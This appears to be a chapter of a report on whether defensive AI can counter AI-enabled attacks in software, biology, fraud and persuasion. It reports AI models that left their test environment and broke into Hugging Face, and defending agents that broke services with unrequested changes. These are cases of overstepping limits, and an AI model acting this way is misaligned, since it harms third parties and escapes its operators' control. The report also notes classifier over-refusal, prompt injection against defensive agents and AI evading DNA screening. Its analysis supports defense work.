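Removing flaws means searching code, writing fixes and testing them. Before a program comes out, its developers set their own deadline for this work, so an attacker's speed hardly matters. Once the developers publish a fix, attackers may have an exploit within hours, so anyone who installs updates by hand once a month is too slow. Automatic updates can solve that problem without AI.

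Filtering means checking each email, file or request before it reaches its target and blocking the dangerous ones. People were always too slow to do this, because even messages sent by humans have to arrive within seconds. With AI, attackers can now produce new variants of their malware until filters no longer detect it, as the Russian espionage group did in 2026. A filter therefore has to analyze what a file does instead of comparing it with a list of known threats.

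After detecting an intruder, defenders have to work out which machines and passwords the intruder reached. An automated attacker makes this investigation harder, mostly because it can leave so many records to read. If an attack left 17,600 recorded actions and an investigator spent one minute on each, the work would take 293 hours, or about seven working weeks. Ten investigators could finish in four days, but the intruder might still have working passwords during that time.

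Response means cutting off a machine, canceling a password or closing an account. An attacker's speed matters most at this stage, because the attack continues until somebody acts. If an agent takes an action every 11 seconds, and an employee needs half an hour to wake up, log in and understand the alert, the agent takes about 160 more actions in that time. People can be fast enough if someone is on duty and the alert is clear, but few small organizations have anyone on duty at night.

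### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent carried out from start to finish. The agent got in through a malicious dataset, which ran code on one of the company's servers. It then collected credentials, such as passwords and access keys, and spread to several groups of internal servers over a weekend. The company found that the agent had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but found no sign that it had altered public models or datasets.

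Hugging Face uses a language model to sort through its security records and separate real warnings from everyday noise, and several of these warnings together revealed the break-in. The attacker's busiest day was Saturday, July 11, with 7,677 actions, or about one every 11 seconds, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face wrote the following Thursday that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so the busiest day was already over. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that part of the delay was in getting the warning to a person.

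To contain the attack, the staff closed the route the agent had used, removed it from the affected servers, rebuilt them and replaced the credentials. They also had to work out from a log of more than 17,000 events what else the agent had touched. They first tried leading closed models through commercial services, but the services' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands, and a defender's request to explain an exploit looks much like an attacker's request for help with it.

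Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The news site The Stack quotes Anthropic as saying it deliberately set the classifiers on its newest models to block some requests it knew were probably harmless. Anthropic had a reason for this, since helping one attacker may do more damage than turning away many defenders, but a defender in the middle of an intrusion can't wait for an appeal of a blocked request.

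The team turned to GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, and ran it on the company's own computers. Agents using the model rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran locally, the analysis did not send any stolen credentials outside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it, but says this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

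On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. The company had been testing the models' hacking ability, using versions that refused fewer requests than the public ones. During the test, the models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI credits Hugging Face's staff and agents with detecting and stopping the activity on their systems. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models through its program for trusted defenders. The security company Sophos points out the irony that people had expected attackers to use open-weight models and defenders to use closed ones.

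The case shows that language models can help detect and reconstruct a real automated intrusion. It also shows that a defender's model can be useful even if it is weaker than the attacker's. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models, but reading a record of an attacker's actions is easier than working out how to attack.

Hugging Face had unusual advantages, though, as an AI company with its own hardware and experts. It also recovered the agent's own logs, according to its technical report, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Most victims would never see such logs. The attacker was also surprisingly careful. Forlini quotes Hugging Face employee Adrien Carreira, who found that the agent had sent every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. An attacker who wanted to destroy data might have done so over the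 weekend, before anyone responded.

One case can't show how often AI detects intruders, because a company has no detection to announce when its AI misses an intruder. It also can't show how much the AI helped, since nobody investigated the same attack without it. Researchers could measure how much AI helps by giving the attack log to two equally skilled teams and letting only one use a model.

### Contests between attacking and defending agents

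Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (October 2025) reported in *Cybersecurity AI* on 23 matches between teams of AI agents. The two teams in a match received identical computers with security flaws. Each team had one agent to attack the other's computer and another to protect its own. Every agent used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and each match lasted 15 minutes. The defending agents had full control of their own computer from the start, while the attacking agents knew only their target's address.

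With two teams in each match, there were 46 attempts at attack and 46 at defense:

| Result | Number out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender fixed at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender fixed a flaw and kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and no attacker got in | 7 | 15.2% |

If a single fix counts as success, the defenders did much better than the attackers, a statistically significant difference. They lost this advantage when success also required keeping services running. When it required keeping attackers out as well, they did worse than the attackers, though the difference could be due to chance. Defending agents often broke services by changing things that weren't vulnerable, such as remote login settings.

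Forty-six attempts are too few to establish the near-parity that Balassone and colleagues report under these stricter rules. Under the strictest rule, their margin of error ranges from a 4-point lead for defenders to a 30-point lead for attackers.

The comparison is also imperfect because both sides could fail at once. Attackers got into 13 machines and failed on 33, but only seven defenders met the strictest standard. In the other 26 failed attacks, the defender had fixed nothing or had let a service go down.

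In the published match results, fixing flaws made no visible difference to whether attackers got in. They got into 8 of the 25 machines where the defender fixed something (32%) and 5 of the 21 where the defender fixed nothing (24%). The number of fixes is therefore a weak indicator of whether a machine is safe. Some defenders may have fixed the wrong flaw, or fixed the right one too late. Some machines may also have been easier both to attack and to fix.

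The matches were short for a multi-step attack, and people sometimes had to redirect agents that went off course. The model is also old by the standards of 2026. Two of the seven researchers work for Alias Robotics, which developed the agent software used in the test, and the researchers recommend that software to defenders. The test is still worth repeating with current models, longer matches and a known list of flaws on each machine, because few other studies have let AI agents attack and defend the same systems at the same time.

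### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested only the first of the four jobs, removing flaws. In an earlier DARPA contest, which ended in 2016, automated systems attacked one another while repairing their own software. The newer contest had no attackers, as Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK*, their study of the competition. Seven finalist teams entered systems that searched real open-source programs for about 143 hours without human help. The organizers had planted flaws in the programs, mostly modeled on past flaws. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models.

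Together, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and fixed 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier, systems had found 37% and fixed 25%. The finalists also found 18 real flaws that the organizers hadn't planted and supplied fixes for 11. On average, a system submitted a fix in 45 minutes.

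DARPA puts the average cost at $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a task can be a proof that a flaw exists, a fix, a check of someone else's report, or a bundle of these, so $152 is not the price of repairing a flaw. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they fixed. A single team might have paid less per flaw, because the seven often searched for and repaired the same ones. Even $8,300 is within the range that companies already pay outsiders just for reporting a serious flaw.

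The planted flaws may have been easier to repair than real ones. The systems did about equally well on planted flaws in C and Java, the contest's two programming languages. But they produced 11 fixes for real flaws in Java and none for the six real flaws they found in C, although the maintainers of one C program were already repairing theirs. Six is a small sample, but many operating systems and network programs are written in C, so it would be worth checking whether newer systems do better.

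The rules were also lenient about mistakes. Scores fell with time, which encouraged teams to submit quickly, and a team whose submissions were only 50% accurate lost just 6% of its points on a challenge. That error rate would be a much greater burden on volunteer maintainers who had to check every report. They would also have to agree on each fix, which was slow for PHP2Shell, so a patch written in 45 minutes would shorten only part of the process.

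After the contest, DARPA paid the finalists to try their systems on widely used software. By March 2026, the systems had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The systems can therefore find flaws outside the contest, though this figure doesn't show how many they missed.

### Good AI against bad AI

In a 2024 interview, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, predicted that smarter, good AIs would take down bad ones, playing the role of police and armies. When the journalist Perrigo asked him what would happen if someone programmed an AI to dominate others, LeCun replied, "it's my good AI against your bad AI." In an earlier debate, he argued that a machine built only to neutralize a dangerous one would always win if the two had similar computing power, because specialized machines beat general ones.

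Defenders who use AI to stop AI attacks need models and computing power at least equal to the attackers'. They also need permission to use their systems, and they have to deploy them quickly.

A defender can fail even with the same model as the attacker. In Balassone and colleagues' matches, where both sides used the same model, attackers got into more than a quarter of the machines. Hugging Face, however, used a weaker model to successfully investigate an intrusion into its systems. Defenders probably need the best models to find flaws before attackers do, but can use somewhat older ones to read logs.

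Equal computing power is harder to achieve than it seems, because attackers can concentrate theirs on one target. Suppose 1,000 companies each spend $100 a day on AI monitoring, and one attacker spends $1,000 a day. The defenders together spend 100 times as much as the attacker, but the company under attack spends only a tenth as much. Pooling the companies' efforts helps protect software they all use, but helps less with each company's own passwords and settings.

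Deployment has been slow where attacks could do the most harm. DARPA introduced its finalists to operators of critical infrastructure, but Theori, which placed third, had signed agreements with fewer than five operators when Cybersecurity Dive spoke to it. Some operators didn't understand how the systems would work on their equipment, some thought their own staff were good enough, and others wanted the help but couldn't get internal approval, which criminals don't need.

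Permission is also a problem. The supplier of a model may refuse the request, as happened to Hugging Face, or an employer may require a person to approve each action. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) points out that human approval can prevent accidents but not deliberate attacks, because an attacker can approve them.

Perrigo objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of open-source AI. LeCun answered that many Americans own powerful weapons even though the police have a legal monopoly on using force. His example shows that a society can function without a complete monopoly, but police also have the authority to pursue an offender, and a company under attack generally doesn't. Hugging Face could remove the agent from its own servers, but only OpenAI could switch the models off. The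 agent had set up its base on an exposed system belonging to a customer of another company, Modal Labs, so "taking down" the attacker there would have meant breaking into a stranger's system.

Some people also argue that if everyone had a powerful AI, the good AIs would win because good people outnumber bad ones. Bengio replies in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that an owner's good intentions don't guarantee that an AI will behave well. The Hugging Face intrusion is an example, since OpenAI meant no harm, although it had deliberately reduced the models' refusals for the test. Bengio also argues that outnumbering attackers may not help, because they can choose the attack that is hardest to defend against, such as a biological weapon that spreads before anyone has a cure.

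Happe and colleagues expect AI agents to favor attackers in the short term, mainly because attacking costs less than defending, but they think the same tools may eventually give more people access to good security. LeCun's claim is more plausible later, once small organizations have working defenses, than while they are still setting them up.

### False alarms and automatic responses

Most of the 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face intrusion failed, but enough worked for the agent to get deeper into the network. A defensive system that was wrong as often would be useless. Even a very accurate one can produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare compared with normal activity.

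Suppose a company records a million events a day and 100 of them belong to an attack. A detector catches 99% of the attack events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would raise 99 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so 9% of its alarms would be real. If each alarm took a person five minutes to check, the company would need 11 or 12 people working full time.

If a second check were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, only about one false alarm a day would pass both checks, along with 98 real ones. Hugging Face's system similarly combined several warnings. But two copies of the same model would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the second check should use a different model or a different kind of evidence.

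Whether a system should act on an alarm by itself depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, L the loss the company avoids by acting now instead of waiting for a person, and C the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting immediately pays off on average if:

*p > C ÷ (C + L)*

If disconnecting a test server by mistake costs $100 and stopping a real attack there saves $10,000, an AI system should act whenever the chance of an attack is above 1%. If taking a hospital's records offline by mistake costs $200,000 and stopping an attack saves $100,000, it should wait until the chance is above 67%. An alarm with a 9% chance of being real would justify disconnecting the test server but not the hospital's records. Companies can let AI take minor, reversible steps immediately, such as making a user log in again, and keep a person on call for the rest.

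The formula assumes that the system does only what its owner authorized. Sophos warns that permission to carry out a task doesn't limit where a model goes, and a defensive agent with broad access could also go beyond what its owner authorized. In Balassone and colleagues' matches, the defending agents that changed login settings were trying to protect the machine.

Attackers can also try to deceive defensive AI. A model that investigates an intrusion has to read emails, files and logs that the attacker may have written. Happe and colleagues note that AI agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a model treats text as an instruction when it should treat it only as data. An attacker could also leave false evidence, or cause so many false alarms that staff stop paying attention. If the system responds automatically, the attacker might even cause it to shut down the company's own services.

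Companies can limit the damage a deceived model can do by letting it read untrusted material and recommend responses, but not act on them. A separate, simple program carries out a response only if it is on a short list of steps that staff can easily reverse. A deceived model could still cause an outage by recommending that a healthy machine be disconnected, but it couldn't delete the company's backups.

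## Biology, fraud and persuasion: how the balance differs from software

Most of the evidence on using AI against AI comes from software, where defenders have unusual advantages. Four questions show how far its lessons carry over to another field:

1. Can defenders remove the weakness for good?
2. How fast can they copy a fix to everyone who needs it?
3. What physical steps does each side have to take?
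4. How much damage does a single failure do?

In software, defenders can often remove a flaw permanently and send the fix around the world in seconds, although installing it everywhere takes longer. Neither side needs much more than computers, and most break-ins harm one organization, which can usually recover.

Biology is very different from software. Nobody can redesign the human body to make infections impossible, vaccines have to reach people one at a time, and both attackers and defenders need laboratories. A single failure could also do enormous harm. The 1918 flu pandemic killed 50 to 100 million people, according to figures cited in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025). Fraud and persuasion, like software attacks, require few physical steps, but they exploit human judgment, which can't be patched the way software can.

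### Asking an AI for a vaccine

If a terrorist's AI can help design a virus, it may seem that everyone else can ask their own AI to design a vaccine. COVID-19 is a good test of this idea, because no earlier vaccine against a new disease had arrived so quickly. These are the steps for Moderna's vaccine:

| Step | Period | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the disease and publishing the virus's genome | Early December 2019 to January 11, 2020 | About 5 weeks |
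| Designing the vaccine | January 11 to 13 | 2 days |
| Making a first batch and testing it before human use | January 13 to March 16 | 9 weeks |
| Trials in people, up to the first results on protection | March 16 to November 16 | 8 months |
| Final checks and US authorization | November 16 to December 18 | 1 month |
| Manufacture and distribution | December 2020 onward | More than a year |

An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved 2 of the 342 days between the genome's publication and the vaccine's US authorization. Distribution took longer, even though companies began large-scale production before the trials ended. At the end of 2021, fewer than a tenth of people in low-income countries had received a dose of any COVID-19 vaccine.

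Moderna could design its COVID-19 vaccine so fast because scientists had studied related viruses for years. AI might save much more time against an unfamiliar pathogen. Design is sometimes the slowest step, and researchers have looked for an HIV vaccine for about 40 years without success. AI can also help choose the most promising candidates for trials. But the trials still take time, because volunteers' immune systems need weeks to respond and researchers then have to wait until enough people in the comparison group fall ill.

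In 2021 the G7 countries backed a plan to have vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. That would require prepared designs and factories on standby as well as faster science. If infections kept doubling every week, 100 infections would still become about two million in 100 days.

Someone who wants to start a pandemic can skip the trials, the authorization and the distribution, because a contagious pathogen spreads on its own. But the attacker must first get the materials, produce a working pathogen without expert colleagues, and avoid infection and arrest. AI can give advice on these problems, but someone still has to do the laboratory work.

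### What the uplift trials found

The largest public trial of AI advice in a laboratory took place in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that stood in for making a virus. A random half could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The others had the internet but no AI models.

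Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) finished the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the results are consistent with models cutting the completion rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. People with models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated a 1.4-fold improvement, also with a wide margin of error. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

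Some people concluded that hands-on skill, which is hard to learn from text, keeps amateurs from making weapons. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that bad advice also held novices back. People could do one part of the work, choosing the right materials, entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having chosen correctly, and 12 of them (21%) succeeded in the laboratory. Their notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and method, which raises the success rate for the hands-on work to as much as 41%.

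Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find more uplift. The 41% figure may overstate how easy the hands-on work was, since people who chose their materials well may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Either way, the 2025 result is a poor guide to how much the models of late 2026 could help a novice.

Models already helped novices greatly in 2025 with biology work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some with a time limit of 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores for comparison. The models' safeguards did little to stop them, since 89.6% of participants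 reported little difficulty getting sensitive information.

*Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose only from 5% to 17%, so the novices still got most answers wrong. This is a fair correction to the headline figure, but the models often did better alone than novices did with them, which suggests that people could use the same models more effectively with practice.

People with some training may be a greater concern than complete novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model gave experts meaningful help on tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, though the experts still had to use their own judgment. Experts are far fewer than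 novices but need much less help to become dangerous.

Hands-on skill may also be a weaker barrier than it seems. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques within days under supervision, or weeks without it. By their estimate, learning to carry out a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose undocumented problems takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to harm need only the basic skills. The 2025 trial is some evidence against this argument, because most participants failed despite having 156 hours in a well-equipped laboratory. An attacker could spend much longer, but would also have to find a laboratory.

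### Safeguards on open-weight models

Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. These companies can also watch for misuse. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for biology research that worried Anthropic, which then blocked the activity. No AI company would have seen these conversations if the scientists had run an open-weight model on their own computers.

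CAISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. It also measured only what people could get by asking, but anyone who runs the model themselves can remove its refusals.

Removing dangerous knowledge before release is therefore more promising. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for shared filters that keep weapons-related material out of training data, and for ways to delete such knowledge so that retraining does not restore it. Removal may work better in biology than it did when Moonshot tried to limit hacking skill, because many customers need a model that can program but few need one with detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens. But biologists who study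 those pathogens need that knowledge, and an agent with internet access could look up some of what its developer removed.

Developers also disagree about what they should measure before release. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which participants had five hours to plan how to recreate a pandemic virus, using either the company's Beam model or Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help. Every participant used a model, so the trial could not show what either model added to an ordinary internet search. The trial was also small, and one result was an extreme outlier. It is more useful for judging whether Beam adds risk beyond models people can already download than for judging whether such models are safe.

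### Biological defenses that don't need a matching AI

Defenders can guard against a biological attack without an AI as capable as the attacker's. Many companies that make synthetic DNA check each order against the genomes of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. These checks restrict access to the material an attacker needs, so they work the same way whether the attacker's model is open or closed. But screening has gaps. Gounder criticizes the US rules on screening, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites tests in which AI agents evaded it better than the median expert. The companies may therefore need AI to keep their screening effective.

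Wastewater monitoring can speed up the first step of the response, detecting the outbreak. Infected people shed traces of a pathogen, sometimes before they feel ill, and one sample from a treatment plant can cover thousands of people. If infections double every week, finding an outbreak two weeks earlier means facing a quarter as many infections. Many current programs look only for particular known pathogens. Finding an unknown one requires sequencing all the genetic material in the sample and identifying what doesn't belong, and AI could help with that.

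Clean indoor air comes closest to removing a biological weakness permanently. Ventilation, filters and some kinds of ultraviolet light reduce the amount of live virus people breathe in, whether or not anyone has identified the virus. If each infected person would otherwise infect 2.5 others, an outbreak shrinks once defenders prevent more than 60% of infections. Better air in schools and offices might not achieve that alone, since people also infect each other at home, but it would slow the spread while scientists worked on a vaccine. Installing the equipment takes years, so it has to happen before an attack.

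These measures don't stop every attacker equally well. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports on an analysis that proposes nine layers of defense. Cutting off information and materials may stop someone working alone, but a government with its own laboratories can mostly get around such limits, so other countries have to deter it. Monitoring and clean air help against both. Wide access to AI mainly adds attackers who work alone.

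### Voice cloning and automated fraud

Voice cloning software needs a recording of someone speaking, sometimes only a few seconds long. It copies the features that make the voice recognizable and can then read any text in that voice. If a fraudster connects it to a language model that writes the replies, the software can hold a live phone call without a human caller.

Automating scam calls lets fraudsters profit from targeting people who were not worth calling before. Suppose one call in 1,000 succeeds and brings in $2,000, so the average call earns $2. A human caller who costs $3 per call would lose money, but software that costs 20 cents per call would make a profit of $1.80. Similarly, wider access to hacking skills exposes companies that a shortage of hackers used to protect.

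The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime in 2024, about a third more than in 2023. Nobody knows how much of those losses were due to AI. Bengio and colleagues found many documented AI scams but little systematic data on how common or costly they are. The best-known cases involved large sums. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the chief financial officer and several colleagues were all fakes.

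Defenders can use AI to detect fakes, but detectors have done much worse outside the laboratory than in it. They learn the traces that particular cloning tools leave, then face newer tools, background noise and phone lines that strip out detail. The Deepfake-Eval-2024 benchmark uses media that circulated online in 2024 rather than fakes made for research. Leading open-source detectors had accuracy scores 45% to 50% lower on it than on older tests. Commercial detectors did better but still fell short of human forensic experts. A fraudster can also download a detector and adjust a fake until it passes.

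Confirming a request through another channel avoids this contest. An employee who gets an urgent call from the boss can hang up and dial the number in the company directory. The fraudster then has to control the second channel too, so the quality of the fake hardly matters. If a cloned voice convinces 90% of people and the fraudster controls the boss's phone in 1% of cases, the fraud works 0.9% of the time, and a perfect clone would raise that only to 1%. A question that only the real person could answer can also work. In 2024, a Ferrari executive stopped a caller who was convincingly imitating the chief executive's voice by asking which book the chief executive had recently recommended.

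People have to call back even when a caller says there is no time, so companies do better to make this compulsory than to leave it to judgment. Calling back does not help against fraud in which the victim never knew the other person. Investment fraud, which often begins with a friendly stranger online, accounted for about $6.6 billion of the losses reported to the FBI in 2024. A language model can maintain thousands of these friendships at once.

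Banks are in a better position to stop these frauds because the money has to pass through an account. They can use AI to look for unusual transfers, delay large payments to new recipients and freeze accounts that collect money from many victims. A bank's AI can judge a payment without working out whether a voice or a friendship is real. However, it will sometimes hold up an honest payment, and cryptocurrency payments may avoid the bank's checks after the first transfer.

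### AI against expert persuaders

Persuasion differs from fraud because changing someone's mind is usually legitimate. Defenders need to know how much more persuasive AI makes a person who wants to mislead others, and whether that person can reach them. The best evidence on persuasiveness comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with almost 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked to an AI or a person who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again.

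In one experiment, AI moved people's opinions by 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters did. The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight paid hours and could win up to £1,000. In another experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers increased it by 7 pence.

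The AI's main advantage was how much it could write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. The number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number that were true, and participants could barely tell when a persuader had made more false claims.

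Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The participants in those experiments had agreed to a conversation about politics, which most people rarely have with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens in ordinary use. They built a general-purpose chatbot, recruited 3,160 people in three US states, and let them get used to it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever a conversation allowed it. Another group used the normal chatbot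 and then had one openly persuasive conversation about it.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in support for a basic income of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Margin of error | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The 1-point change could easily be zero, though a more sensitive three-question scale did pick up a small effect. The chatbot had few openings to mention basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw the message, even after Velez and colleagues added features to bring up economic topics more often. Rarity was only part of the reason for the weak result. Even among people who saw the message, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of that of one open conversation, which suggests that a passing remark persuades much less than a sustained argument.

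The open conversation's advantage may be smaller than it looks, because Velez and colleagues measured its effect immediately afterward. If it faded as much as the effects in the British experiments, the 21 points would shrink to about 3 within a year. That is still larger than the covert chatbot's effect, but the comparison is rough because the countries and topics differ.

Both studies suggest that reach limits AI persuasion more than skill does. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets a highly persuasive model but still has to find people who will talk to it for ten minutes or more. The covert experiment tested a more powerful attacker, a company that already runs a chatbot people use every week. Even that company would risk losing users, because people in the covert group rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. These findings are less reassuring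 about a close election, where a one-point shift could matter, or about fraud, where one persuaded victim is enough.

### What a defensive AI would do about persuasion

An AI that defends people against persuasion has no clear equivalent of a software flaw to fix. A person who couldn't be persuaded by anything would be safe from propaganda but would also ignore good arguments. Filtering persuasive messages would block honest campaigners along with dishonest ones, and whoever set the filter would gain a good deal of political power.

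A second AI could instead argue the other side as quickly as the first. But if persuasion depends on the number of claims, this might leave people with 70 claims to judge instead of 35, many of them false. It would also make the second AI's owner a persuader. The second AI would be better used to check claims, because participants in the British experiments were poor at noticing false ones. Researchers could test this by giving some people a fact-checking AI during the conversation, then comparing the accuracy of their beliefs with that of people who didn't have one. They would need to measure accuracy because a change in opinion alone wouldn't show whether the AI had protected anyone.

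Other defenses need little or no AI. Limiting the length and speed of replies removed the AI's advantage over trained debaters, and a messaging service could set the same limits. But the AI would still be as persuasive as an elite debater and could talk to thousands of people at once, so the service would also have to limit fake accounts. Labels may not help much, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which marking a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. Velez and colleagues suggest having outsiders regularly send chatbots the same questions and check the answers for political changes. That would work for a popular chatbot but not for private messages from someone running an open-weight model.

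### Ranking the fields

The table ranks the four fields by how well defenders can use AI to answer AI, from best to worst.

| Field | Can defenders remove the weakness? | How fast can they copy a fix? | Physical steps | Damage from a single failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Often | In seconds, though installation is slower | Few for either side | Usually limited to one organization |
| Fraud | Partly, through compulsory checks | Quickly within a bank, slowly among families | The money has to pass through accounts | Usually limited to one victim |
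| Persuasion | No | There is no agreed fix | Few, but the attacker needs an audience | Usually small and often temporary |
| Biology | Rarely, though clean air helps | Over months or years | Laboratories for attackers, trials and factories for defenders | Possibly millions of deaths |

Software fairly clearly ranks highest for defenders, because AI systems have already found and repaired real flaws in it. Biology fairly clearly ranks lowest when the threat is a new contagious disease, because AI speeds up vaccine design much more than trials or distribution. It would rank higher if governments had already tested vaccine designs and set aside factories to make the vaccines. Poisons and diseases that don't spread between people would also rank higher, because each attack harms only the people it reaches directly.

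Ranking fraud above persuasion is closer to a guess. Fraud ranks higher because banks can see and stop payments and people mostly agree on what counts as fraud, but no good experiment has tested AI fraudsters against a bank's AI. The ranking also leaves out how likely an attack is and how well other defenses work. A company that always calls back before sending money may be safer from cloned voices than one with an excellent detector. Similarly, air filters and ventilation don't require the defender to have better AI than the attacker.

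## When using defensive AI becomes depending on it

People already depend on AI to filter email and check card payments, but most organizations could still manage without the newer systems that find software flaws or respond to intruders. One test of whether an owner depends on a system or merely uses it is whether they could switch it off for a month without unacceptable harm. A month is long enough for attackers to notice and take advantage, but too short for most owners to build a replacement.

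The cost of the month is roughly:

*cost = attacks × (chance of success without the system − chance with it) × average loss + cost of stopgaps*

Attackers affect whether a company depends on its defensive AI as much as the system itself does. If the number of attacks grows tenfold, the first part of the cost does too, so a company can come to depend on a system without changing it. The acceptable level of loss is a judgment, and a company may accept losses that its customers would not, especially if the customers bear most of them.

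### Spam filters and card-fraud checks

Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, including nearly 10 million spam emails a minute, according to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*. At that blocking rate, someone who now sees one unwanted message a week would get at least 1,000 without the filter, and would have to find the real mail among them.

The filter also has to keep adapting. Google reports that 63% of the malicious documents Gmail blocks differ from day to day, so a list of yesterday's documents would catch only about 37% of today's.

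Gmail's spam checks partly failed for 4 hours and 53 minutes on January 24, 2026. Google's *Incident affecting Gmail* (2026) explains that a brief fault set off so many automatic retries that they overloaded the system. Gmail kept delivering mail, mostly with delays of 10 minutes or less, and put a warning on messages it hadn't scanned. Google gives no figure for any fraud that followed. The failure was too short for criminals to plan around, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if the checks failed for a month.

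The value of card-fraud checks is easier to estimate. UK banks and card companies stopped £1.33 billion of card fraud in 2025 and failed to stop £595 million, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). They therefore blocked about 69% by value, though not all of that was due to AI. If criminals carried on as before, a month without any of these checks would raise losses from about £50 million to £161 million. The higher figure would still be only about 0.2% of what people spend on cards.

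If banks lost their fraud detection for a month, criminals would probably use stolen card numbers as fast as they could, and banks would start refusing payments. Something similar happened in Germany in August 2025, when PayPal's filter for fraudulent direct debits reportedly failed. Business Recorder's *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns* cites a newspaper's estimate of the amount blocked, although a banking source told Reuters it was between hundreds of millions and billions. Blocked payments might therefore do as much harm to honest customers as theft would do to its victims.

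### Vulnerability finding and automated response

Defenders keep the benefits of finding vulnerabilities with AI even after they stop using it. The 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150 will stay fixed even if Mozilla never uses Mythos Preview again. Losing the model for a month would only delay the discovery of other flaws. That delay becomes more dangerous as downloadable models improve, because attackers can use them to keep searching in the meantime.

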